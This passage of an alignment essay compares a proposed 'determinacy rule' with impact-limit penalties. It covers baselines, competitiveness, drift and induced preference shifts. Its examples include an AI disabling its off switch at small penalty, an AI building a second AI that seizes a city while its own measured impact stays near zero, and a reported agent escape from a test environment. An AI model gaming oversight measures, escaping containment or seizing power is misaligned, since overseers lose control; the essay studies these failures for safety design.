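It is also hard to agree on what an agent can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools into five classes, from harmless to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the original list. The hints that come with the tools gave a different class from the list for 118 of the 481 tools the researchers could compare.

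Agent developers have mostly replaced measures of how much an action changes with lists of particular tools, rules and permissions. That is sensible for an office assistant with a known set of tools, but somebody has to judge every entry. Impact limits were originally attractive because nobody would have to make those judgments.

### Large changes and unclear ones

The size of a change and the clarity of its result are separate matters, as these cases show:

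| | Human questions keep clear answers | A human question loses its clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Small impact** | A guard fits a new lock to the vault | Surgeons replace one volunteer's neurons with devices |
| **Large impact** | An AI ends malaria, or an AI kills everyone | A machine that replaces neurons spreads to everyone on Earth |

Ending malaria would be an enormous change. Many people who would have died would live and have children, and the economies of whole countries would change. All three measures would penalise it. Even relative reachability, which counts only losses, would do so because a world with the parasite could no longer be reached. The determinacy rule would allow it, because it would still be clear who is alive, who is healthy and who is related to whom.

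The volunteer's operation has a tiny impact by comparison. If the devices copy her neurons well, she keeps her job, votes as she would have and sends the same birthday cards, so Armstrong and Levinstein's variables hardly change. A better copy lowers the penalty without settling whether she is the same person. Relative reachability does penalize the operation, because nobody can restore her old neurons. But it gives every situation equal weight, so this loss may count for no more than the loss of a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some situations more weight and learning the weights from human feedback, which would again bring in people's judgments about what matters.

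The determinacy rule alone doesn't stop an AI from killing everyone, because the question "are they alive?" would still have a clear answer. The rule therefore needs a separate judgment of good and bad. An impact limit would normally stop the AI without such a judgment, because the change is so large. But it would also discourage the AI from deflecting an asteroid that was about to kill everyone, since saving them would be an equally large change from what would happen if the AI did nothing.

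Designers of an impact limit have to supply a baseline and a measure of change. For the determinacy rule, they have to supply a list of questions and a detector of unclear cases, and the detector needs an honest account of what a plan will do. Impact limits have an advantage here, because an AI could in principle calculate its impact from the predictor's own categories without translating anything into human terms.

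The determinacy rule can't do without a baseline altogether, though. Without one, the vault's AI would have to stop an unrelated company from uploading people, much as the agent in the restaurant had to stop the customer from eating. The rule should count only the unclarity that the AI adds:

added(plan) = max(0, P(unclear | plan) − P(unclear | baseline))

A plan that leaves the company alone then adds nothing and passes.

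The choice of baseline then matters as much as it did for the vase. Suppose the company is about to upload a patient against her will, and someone asks the AI to rescue her. In a world where the AI never acted, it would be unclear whether she is still alive. With that world as the baseline, the AI could rescue her and then upload her itself, and the formula would give zero. If the baseline is doing nothing at the current step, the upload counts in full, because she is safe by then. (A baseline that moves forward at every step brings a different danger, since many small changes can add up.)

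Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when inaction leads to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from spilling it. Similarly, if a surgical robot stopped halfway through an operation, it might be unclear whether the patient was alive. Many strange things the robot could do to her would leave matters no less clear than that. Here too, designers would need a default suited to the work, such as completing the operation in the ordinary way.

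### Whether measures of change avoid the problem of concepts

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that their variables don't need exact meanings. They could define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the AI could still compare how likely that noise is with and without its own activity. An impact measure of this kind always produces a number, however strange the world becomes, whereas the question "is this the same diamond?" may have no clear answer in a strange enough world.

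Attainable utility has an exact definition, but people adopted it because it tracks an agent's power and side effects, and Armstrong has since argued that this connection fails in less typical situations. In typical situations, an agent that hasn't changed its ability to pursue a range of other goals probably hasn't taken control of anything or broken much. But power and side effects aren't part of the definition, so in less typical situations an agent could keep its attainable utility steady while gaining power or doing great damage. The penalty then no longer limits power or side effects, whether the concept of a side effect has broken down or only its correlation with attainable utility has.

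The off-switch test gives a mild example of an impact measure going wrong. Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 per step, and each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. If the agent disables the switch now, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so its attainable utility is 249. The penalty for escaping human control is therefore 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing longer forecasts in which the agent keeps doing nothing. They could see the error because they already knew what the measure should penalise.

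In a more worrying case, the vault's AI builds a second AI that protects the diamond by taking over the city. It also instructs the second AI to keep the vault's AI exactly as capable as it would otherwise have been. Attainable utility preservation compares only what the vault's AI can achieve, so the penalty may be close to zero even though the second AI now controls the city. An agent's own abilities are usually a good sign of how much power it has created, but here the second AI holds that power.

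The rebuilt diamond is a problem for measures based on reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The nightly rebuilding could meet all three if it happens in private. These conditions work well for a computer file, since people rarely care whether they have the original or a perfect copy. But applying them to a stone or a person assumes that the rebuilt one is the original, when that question has no answer. Relative reachability involves the same assumption if it describes situations by which kind of atom is in which place, because the rebuilt stone then counts as a return to the original situation.

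One reply is that a penalty can include many measures, so a plan would have to defeat all of them. Turner and colleagues found some evidence for this. Five random goals were enough on a small map, and one was enough in SafeLife, probably because damage that makes one goal harder tends to affect many others too. This should make a takeover hard to hide, but it helps much less with the diamond and the volunteer, where almost every measure stays the same because the copy is good.

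A better defense of impact limits is that a working limit keeps the AI in typical situations, where the measure of impact is reliable. This may be enough for an AI that uses familiar methods. But a planner has to score strange plans before it can reject them. If the measure underrates the impact of some, the planner's search will tend to pick those, just as it would pick unclear plans that a detector wrongly passed. Conservative planning, which keeps an AI to familiar methods, would remove many of these plans first.

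An AI might instead learn what "low impact" means from ordinary cases and apply the concept elsewhere. Armstrong and Levinstein considered this for the two AIs with the laser, because their trick fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other. Each AI would have to learn what counts as low impact when the other is off, then apply the concept when the other is on. One concept that fits all the cases with the other AI off, though, is "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". People can see that this is absurd, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to make an AI distinguish such artificial concepts from natural ones. Extending "diamond" or "alive" to new cases poses much the same difficulty, and a general solution would help impact limits as much as it would help the determinacy rule.

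Measures of change avoid one part of the problem because the AI always has a number. But using them still requires knowing where that number no longer measures what people think it measures.

### Using both

An AI could apply both tests and ask people first if a plan fails either one. It would ask about ending malaria because the change is so large, and about replacing the volunteer's neurons because that leaves a question without a clear answer. It would also say which test the plan failed, since people need different information in each case. For malaria, they would want to know what else will change, while the volunteer would want to know exactly what the surgeons will replace.

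Each rule also blocks some plans that the other would allow. Arbital notes that an AI told to minimise its impact might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes. Frozen people would be neither clearly alive nor clearly dead, so the determinacy rule would forbid this plan unless they had agreed to it. Conversely, an AI could keep the answers to human questions clear by seizing every laboratory that might work on uploading, which an impact limit would forbid but the determinacy rule would not.

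The impact limit could also leave fewer unclear plans for the detector to catch. In the example of a planner that examines a million unclear plans, about 100 got past the detector. If an impact limit had first removed 99% of the plans, about one would have got past. This assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss the small plans that remain, but it may well be, since near-perfect copies leave so little for either test to detect.

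Neither test catches a small change with a clear but bad result, such as the fake diamond or the paperclip advertisement, so people would still need honest reporting and some protection against manipulation.

Overman and Bayati's method suggests one way to build the combination. Some of the overseers could rate how clear the answers to particular questions would be after an action. If cᵢ(a) is the rating for question i, the extra penalty would be

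sum over i of max(0, cᵢ(a₀) − cᵢ(a))

Under this rule, the penalty should count only losses of clarity, because an AI that helps people settle an unclear question has done nothing wrong. But the AI could accept the penalty in exchange for being more useful, so a cap on lost clarity would be safer for questions such as whether people are alive.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) prevents such trades by ranking an assistant's aims. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing the task. The low-impact aim is a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the assistant's beliefs about the world, since the assistant can't observe everything. The aims' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference or truthfulness. Nayebi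 proves that, in a one-round model, the assistant's best policy is to wait for a person's decision, send only true messages and choose the action with the least impact.

The determinacy rule would fit near the top of this ranking, but it can't be expressed under Nayebi's definition of truth, which makes every message the assistant can send either true or false in every situation. If the assistant tells the owner of a rebuilt diamond that the same stone is in the vault, that message must count as either the truth or a lie. Like the reporter, the assistant would need "unclear" as a third option.

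## What the rule costs in capability and competition

An AI that follows the determinacy rule gives up some plans that a less careful AI would carry out. Its owner pays for this in four ways:

- Some good plans really do leave a human question without an answer, and the AI drops them unless people approve.
- The detector wrongly flags some plans whose results are perfectly clear.
- People need time to consider each plan the AI brings them.
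- Rivals who ignore the rule gain ground in the meantime.

The remedies differ, as a hypothetical year at the vault shows. Suppose the AI finds 1,000 useful plans, five of which would leave a question unclear. The detector catches all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 995, or about 20 plans. If the owner takes two days over each of the 25 warnings, she spends 50 days deciding, 40 of them on plans that didn't need her approval. She approves three of the five unclear plans and refuses two, including one she would have been happy with.

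A better detector could save her 40 days but wouldn't bring back the good plan she refused. Deciding faster would also save time, but an owner who hurries through 25 warnings, most of them false, may stop reading them. How far she falls behind depends on whether the owners of other vaults follow the same rule. If they all do, she may not fall behind at all, though everyone still bears the other three losses.

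AI developers already accept some delay for other safety reasons. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's leaders said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

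### Strange means and strange results

The rule would reduce capability and competitiveness far more if it banned every plan that people can't follow. In the discussion of automated ontology identification, one of the post's authors considered outlawing very sophisticated plans, but objected that this meant "losing competitiveness with systems that are more lax on safety". Christiano and colleagues have the same worry. They say nobody has to build an AI that picks incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences, but if such AIs turn out to be very effective, someone may well deploy one despite the risk.

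The determinacy rule doesn't need such a broad ban, because a plan can work in a way nobody understands and still have a result that everyone can describe. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is highly unlikely to be found by brute force but extremely quick to verify, so people can know that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions without understanding the search.

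Much of what people want from a powerful AI leaves human questions with clear answers, even when its methods or designs are unfamiliar. Even if no chemist could retrace the search that produced a drug, it would still be clear whether the patient was alive and free of her tumour. Similarly, stranger designs for chips, batteries and locks don't make it harder to say what counts as a working one.

The counterexample is unusually easy, though, because anyone can check it. "Will this lock keep thieves out?" also has a clear answer, but if an AI designed the lock by reasoning that nobody followed, the owner may have to trust the AI's answer. Allowing strange methods therefore reduces the capability and competitiveness lost to the rule, but makes the rule depend more on honest reporting.

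Means and results are also hard to separate in some plans. Storing the diamond as data overnight is a means of having it on the pedestal in the morning, but having only the data at midnight is already a strange result. A rule that covers every step forbids this, along with many harmless industrial processes that pass through odd intermediate states. A reasonable compromise is to judge only the final state of machines and materials, but every step of anything done to people.

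### Projects that need unclear results

Fewer valuable projects than one might expect require situations where human questions lack clear answers. Producing cheap energy and settling other planets don't, and even curing ageing might not. If doctors kept a woman's body in repair with ordinary cells until she was 200, nobody would doubt that she was alive or that she was the same woman.

A more extreme change to human biology would be to surgically link two brains so closely that the two people shared memories and finished each other's decisions. It might then be unclear how many people there were and which of them had agreed to anything. Some people may badly want this. The rule requires them to wait until they and everyone else affected have approved, and it gives an AI no reason to work on the technique in the meantime.

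Mind uploading could have commercial uses as well as medical ones. A company that could run a thousand copies of its best engineer would have a large advantage over a company with only one of her, but there might be no correct answer to the question of which copy owns her house. A careful company may not lose much by abstaining, because AI systems can already be copied and run in parallel, which offers another way to get something close to a thousand engineers.

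That alternative is most awkward when applied to the creation of new kinds of minds. Suppose the designers put "Is anyone suffering?" on the list of questions. If AI workers are so unlike people and animals that there is no fact about whether they suffer, then building more of them makes the question unclear and breaks the rule. If there is a fact that nobody has discovered, the question still has a definite answer and the rule allows building them. Nobody knows which is true, so a careful detector might flag running AI systems at all.

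The designers could avoid this by restricting the list to people who are already alive. That would make the rule much easier to follow, but it would leave any new minds unprotected, and they might be the ones who most needed protection. How much the rule limits capability and competitiveness therefore depends a good deal on whom it is meant to cover.

### Competing on behalf of people who live ordinary lives

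Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI can follow the rule and still compete with rivals. It can use plans that people can't understand to acquire flexible influence, meaning money, computing power or anything else that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. Meanwhile, it keeps those people safe and their daily lives familiar, even if they can't understand what it does with its factories and contracts.

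The AI doesn't have to predict what those people will want in the distant future, because influence is useful for almost any goal. It needs to plan that far ahead only if it is competing with an AI that seeks power for itself. Such a rival has to work out how to gather resources that later copies of itself will use to gather more. Christiano and colleagues hope that an equally capable AI can do the same reasoning on people's behalf, though it must also understand what counts as keeping them safe.

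The rule works only if people are content to wait and the AI can keep them safe without falling behind. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the people taking part are basically reasonable, and that the AI is as capable as its rivals, can reason at a basic level about what people want, and answers questions about its forecasts honestly.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) had already set out the idea that people can keep up with such rivals. Its name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, and they can't both win.

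In Christiano's version, an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much, and people as a whole keep 99%. (Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.) This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of similar size has a matching strategy that brings it a similar amount of flexible influence.

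This is quite plausible for making money. If the rival invents a better factory, a careful AI can build the same factory and pay the profits into a different account. The determinacy rule only gets in the way if the factory works by changing people.

Christiano says there is no clean argument for the assumption and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is failing to align AI in the first place, but human fragility matters more for the determinacy rule. People need air, food and functioning ecosystems, while an AI whose only goal is making paperclips may not, so it can threaten to release a plague and people have no equivalent threat. As an extreme defence, he thinks an AI could store people and revive them later, though he expects that this will almost certainly be unnecessary and that most people would hate it. The determinacy rule would require people's permission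 for this, as it would for freezing them, so designers who want to keep the defence available would have to ask well before any emergency.

People also care about things other than long-run influence. If the AI has 1% of the resources and puts all of it into gaining influence, while people put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI supplies 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total invested. And a majority can't copy some strategies. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, but the other 99% can't sensibly make the same threat, because it would destroy what they want to keep.

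In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai saw a basic tension between respecting what users want in the short term and competing well in the long term. He argued that users make mistakes, including failing to understand complex strategies, which keeps them from copying those strategies. Christiano answered that he had in mind a broad short-term wish, roughly "gain influence that I can use later", rather than an instruction to start a particular kind of company. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes. He suspected that Christiano meant narrow wishes when arguing for safety and broad ones when arguing for competitiveness.

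The determinacy rule partly avoids this tension, because it lets an AI follow the broad instruction by means its users don't understand and restricts only what may happen to the things they ask about. But the rule then relies mostly on the assumption that users get honest answers.

Another comment used a small game to show that having the same moves as a rival isn't enough. Players A and B each value their own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

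B would press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can work this out, and compares three numbers:

| A's choice | What A expects |
|---|---|
| Press | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass, after which B presses | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | 2 |

So A surrenders, even though it moves first and has every option that B has, because it considers the disaster worse than B's victory. The argument about 99 groups relies on one side's gain being exactly the other side's loss, which isn't true when either side could ruin the world. The owners of a careful AI could easily end up in A's position.

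Another objection is that an actor with 1% of the resources might not compete for influence at all. If it had kept its existence secret, it could try to kill everyone else in a surprise attack. The strategy-stealing argument has to exclude this possibility. Christiano and colleagues' answer is therefore most convincing when careful people start with most of the resources and nobody can win by a single attack. In that situation, the determinacy rule rules out few of the strategies worth stealing, because nearly all of them depend on machines and money.

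### What a small handicap does over time

Suppose two actors start out equal. One follows the rule and grows by 20% a year, and the other ignores it and grows by 25%. After t years, the careful actor's share of their combined resources is

share = 1.20ᵗ / (1.20ᵗ + 1.25ᵗ)

After 20 years the careful actor is 38 times as large as it was, and the other is 87 times as large, so the careful actor's share has fallen from 50% to about 31%. The starting point matters enormously, as the last column shows:

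| Years | Careful actor starts with 50% | Careful actor starts with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 98% |
| 50 | 11% | 93% |
| 100 | 2% | 63% |

A careful majority of 99% would keep the lead for about 113 years. That may be long enough to decide what to do about uploading. An actor that starts level with its rival has much less time.

Lasting handicaps also do far more harm than single delays. If both actors grow by 25% a year and one stands still for a year, its share drops to 44% and stays there, whereas a single six-week stop leaves it with 49.4%. So an AI that pauses occasionally for an important decision may fall only slightly behind, while one whose detector raises false alarms every week keeps falling further behind. Designers therefore have good reason to spend more effort on reducing false alarms than on speeding up the rare decisions that really need human approval.

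The model leaves out almost everything else. Its growth rates are invented and constant, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could quickly widen a small gap. The careful actor can't copy the other's inventions, though in practice copying would narrow the gap. The model also leaves out war. A rival with 69% of the resources might take the remaining 31%, or the smaller side might still be able to defend itself.

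It also assumes that the faster actor is safe. If ignoring the rule carries a 4% chance each year of losing everything, the faster actor's expected annual growth factor is 1.25 × 0.96 = 1.20, the same as the careful actor's, and it has only a 44% chance of lasting 20 years. But the careful actor's caution doesn't protect it if the faster actor's disaster destroys them both.

### Sharing the cost by agreement

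Each actor keeps half of the total whether both follow the rule or both ignore it, but after 20 years both are more than twice as rich if they ignore it. An actor that cares only about its share does better by ignoring the rule whatever the other does. Its share rises from 50% to 69% if the other follows the rule, and from 31% to 50% if the other doesn't. Promises alone are therefore unlikely to hold, so an agreement needs a way for each side to see what the other is doing. Even a perfect agreement only stops actors from losing share to rivals. Everyone who joins still has to give up plans, deal with false alarms and accept delays.

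Christiano has suggested a way to keep competition from deciding what people become. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future. They could agree to stop competing until they have thought it through, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an advantage. Or they could let their AIs compete while they themselves live and think at their own pace, which Christiano calls decoupling deliberation from competition. An agreement to follow the determinacy rule would fit this approach well, because the rule leaves factories and research free to change and slows only changes that would leave questions about people without answers.

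Christiano doesn't expect decoupling to be complete. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to think well, and every conversation is a chance for one to manipulate the other. Competition also limits bad reasoning to some extent, since a community that reasons very badly normally falls behind others. Christiano finds it a little frightening to remove that check.

Timing is another difficulty. Before Alice and Bob know who will come out ahead, both have reason to promise to treat the loser well, but the winner has less reason to promise anything once the outcome is obvious. Likewise, a ban on unapproved uploading would be much easier to agree on while no company sells uploads than after one has a million customers.

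In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if a developer didn't.

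Altman and Brockman favor perplexity as the shared measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge amount of writing. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of a text before seeing it, and there are N pieces, then

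loss = −(1/N) × sum over i of ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing perplexity numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan saw three drawbacks in limits based on loss, one of which is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. A Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), includes some of the figures. OpenAI's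 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan's other objections are that developers could make the number look worse without weakening the model, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

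In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a simple cap would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development. They point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that the ability of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as ability at the frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from given, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

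All of these measures would limit how capable an AI is, but capability doesn't determine how strange its results are. A model far below any likely limit could help run a clinic that replaces people's neurons, while one far above it could work only on algebra without ever creating a situation where a human question has no clear answer. A capability limit might still help the determinacy rule indirectly, since a weaker planner finds fewer strange plans and people have longer to consider the ones it does find. The first limit in OpenAI's proposal would also depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and the determinacy rule requires such monitoring too.

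Developers who wanted to share the burden of the determinacy rule itself would have to count other things, such as how many patients have had more than 1% of their neurons replaced and whether those patients agreed beforehand. Inspectors could check this at a clinic without access to anyone's model. But they could look only for changes that someone had thought to list, and a rival with a powerful planner might be the first to find a change that wasn't on the list.

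## How small clear steps can lead out of the familiar range

The determinacy rule applies to one plan at a time, but an AI will carry out many plans over the years. Each plan could seem to leave human questions with clear answers, yet the series could still end in a situation that people would have refused to enter in one step.

Suppose the woman with the brain disease has an operation every month in which surgeons replace a random 1% of her neurons, natural and artificial alike. Before each operation, the AI checks whether the woman who wakes up will be the same person as the woman who went to sleep. Few people think changing 1% of someone's neurons turns her into somebody else, so the answer is a clear "yes" every time. But after n operations, only 0.99ⁿ of her original neurons remain.

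A step-by-step comparison sets each state sₜ against the one before it. An anchored comparison sets it against the starting state s₀:

step by step: similarity(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) ≥ 0.99

anchored: similarity(sₜ, s₀) ≥ 0.90

| Operations | Original neurons left | Step by step | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10 | 90.4% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 11 | 89.5% | Allowed | Forbidden |
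| 50 | 60.5% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 100 | 36.6% | Allowed | Forbidden |

A perfect detector of unclear cases could tell directly whether "Is she the woman who first came to the hospital?" still has an answer, so it wouldn't need to compare cases. A real detector will probably judge a new case partly by how close it is to cases people have already accepted. If people keep adding the latest result to those cases, the detector ends up comparing each step with the one before, even if its designers didn't intend that.

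Small risks add up over many plans, as they do over a long list of questions. If 100 plans each carry a risk of 0.01, the most the cap allows, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaves the determinate range is about 63%. A planner could also get a forbidden plan past the cap by splitting it into a hundred parts. Designers could prevent this by capping the AI's total risk for the year as well as the risk of each plan.

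Small steps lead farthest when they all go in the same direction. A hundred equal steps in one direction end 100 step-lengths from the start, while the same number in random directions mostly cancel out and typically end about 10 step-lengths away. Drift is therefore most dangerous when something keeps pushing in one direction, such as a planner that scores a little better with every neuron it replaces.

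### What a fixed starting point rules out

Ordinary history would fail an anchored test. A rule made in 1826 that the world must stay 90% similar to how it was then would have stopped railways, anaesthetics and most of today's cities. A woman of fifty would also fail the test, because she has little in common with herself at five, though nobody doubts that she is the same person.

It is better to require that the original questions stay clear than that the world stay similar. The AI would keep the original list of questions and check whether each still has a clear answer, however much else has changed. Growing up passes this test, and so do railways, but some welcome inventions fail it. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, it became arguable whether some patients were alive. Egg donation made it arguable who a child's mother is. Strictly applying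 the test with a list of questions fixed in 1900 would have ruled out both inventions, though few people now would want to give up ventilators.

People could instead approve a new starting point from time to time. But if each approval allows another 10% of change, ten approvals leave only about 35% of the original (0.9¹⁰), so the drift continues in fewer and larger steps. The AI can reduce this danger by showing people, at every request, the total distance from the first starting point and where the series seems to be heading. The woman can then decide about the whole course of treatment before it begins, but people can't do the same for a century of inventions because nobody knows what the later ones will be.

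So far only the world has changed, while the people judging it and the meanings of their words have stayed the same. But over decades, the meaning of "healthy" could shift even if patients' bodies don't change. The people who use the word could also become worse at judging. An anchored comparison of brains or vaults would detect neither change.

### When a category moves

People can change how they apply a category within a single sitting. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) first describes an experiment in which 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in stages to 6%. The first group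 judged the last 200 dots as it had judged the first 200, but the second group began to call dots blue that it had earlier called not blue.

Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift. Neither did asking them to be consistent or offering $10 to the five most consistent participants, though the money seems to have weakened the shift. When the researchers made blue dots more common, people narrowed their category of blue.

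Levari and colleagues found that moral judgments also shifted. They asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and decide on 240 short research proposals. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, such as a study that gives volunteers a plant as a remedy for itching when the plant actually causes itching.

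These were short experiments on Harvard students, so they don't show how fast or how far a society's concepts move. The direction isn't certain either. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on visual search had found the opposite: when targets are rare, people become less willing to count an ambiguous item as a target, and they miss more of the targets.

Either effect would cause trouble for the determinacy rule, which makes unclear cases rare on purpose. Human reviewers who rarely see an unclear plan might start calling clear plans unclear, which would waste good plans, or they might stop noticing the unclear ones. One precaution would be to mix a steady share of invented unclear cases into the reviewers' work. In the experiments, the judgments of people who saw a steady share of blue dots didn't shift.

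The rule can also fail to detect that a category has moved. Suppose the list includes "Has anyone been hurt?" The question may have a clear answer every day for twenty years while "hurt" comes to cover much more or much less than it does now. To detect this, people could keep a dated set of labelled cases and have later reviewers label them again without seeing the old labels. A difference would show that the category had moved, but not whether the change was a mistake. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether wider concepts of aggression or prejudice are good. They think a shopper should judge ripeness by the bananas available, but a radiologist shouldn't change what counts as a tumour according to how many tumours there are.

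AI could speed up such changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) says that AI writing tools already influence what people create by suggesting phrasings, and that AI output then enters the training data of later AIs. Its example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies.

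The harm from Sydney was small, but the same loop could affect a detector that learns from human writing what "alive" or "safe" means. If AIs wrote or edited much of that writing, the detector would be learning partly from AIs. Developers could keep a collection of older texts for comparison, though it would contain nothing about newer inventions.

### When the judges change

Air that drives people mad too slowly for anyone to notice also affects the people who judge the AI's plans. If the AI asks a man who has breathed it for years to approve an exotic transformation, he will answer sincerely, but his earlier self would not have trusted that answer.

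Christiano and colleagues want the AI to keep people in conditions like those they are adapted to. It can do this without understanding what the air does. When something has to change, it can look for the new conditions most like the old ones. If it is unsure, it can shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because air doesn't try to get around the precautions. They see this more as a general difficulty of fast technological change than as an alignment problem.

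This advice is sensible for air, where the safe mixture is known and easy to maintain. It is less helpful for schools, cities or friendships with AIs, because nobody knows which features of past life good judgment depends on. Keeping all of them would be another anchored rule, with the same drawback. A less demanding precaution is to have some volunteers keep to the older conditions and to compare their judgments with everyone else's from time to time. If the judgments diverged, people would at least know that something had changed, and could investigate before approving anything irreversible.

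AI can also change what people want. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, can have an incentive to do this because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to measure and discourage such changes before anyone deploys a system.

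They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and the item the user chooses as another list xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement, xₜ·uₜ. They don't try to define a bad change. They name a few "safe" ones and measure how far the system departs from those:

D = sum over t of the expected value of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

Here uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what the user's preferences would have been on a safe path. D is large when people's choices satisfy the preferences they developed under the system but wouldn't have satisfied the safe ones. Preferences never change on one safe path, and on the other they change as they would if the user saw randomly chosen items, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

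Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. They compared a short-sighted system, which seeks engagement only at the next choice, with one that plans ahead. They then retrained the planning system to score well by both the safe preferences and the current ones. The table gives total engagement as measured by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the choices | Short-sighted | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with penalty |
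|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user developed under the system | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both safe paths. The penalty worked almost as well when the system had to learn from past choices how preferences change.

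The random-item path suggests a way around the main drawback of anchoring. It lets the standard move as people change, but the recommender can't steer it. Someone who would have taken up chess anyway can do so without any penalty. As with baselines for impact limits, though, the result depends on which baseline is used. A random feed also influences people, and nobody could say what a whole society would have come to want without AI.

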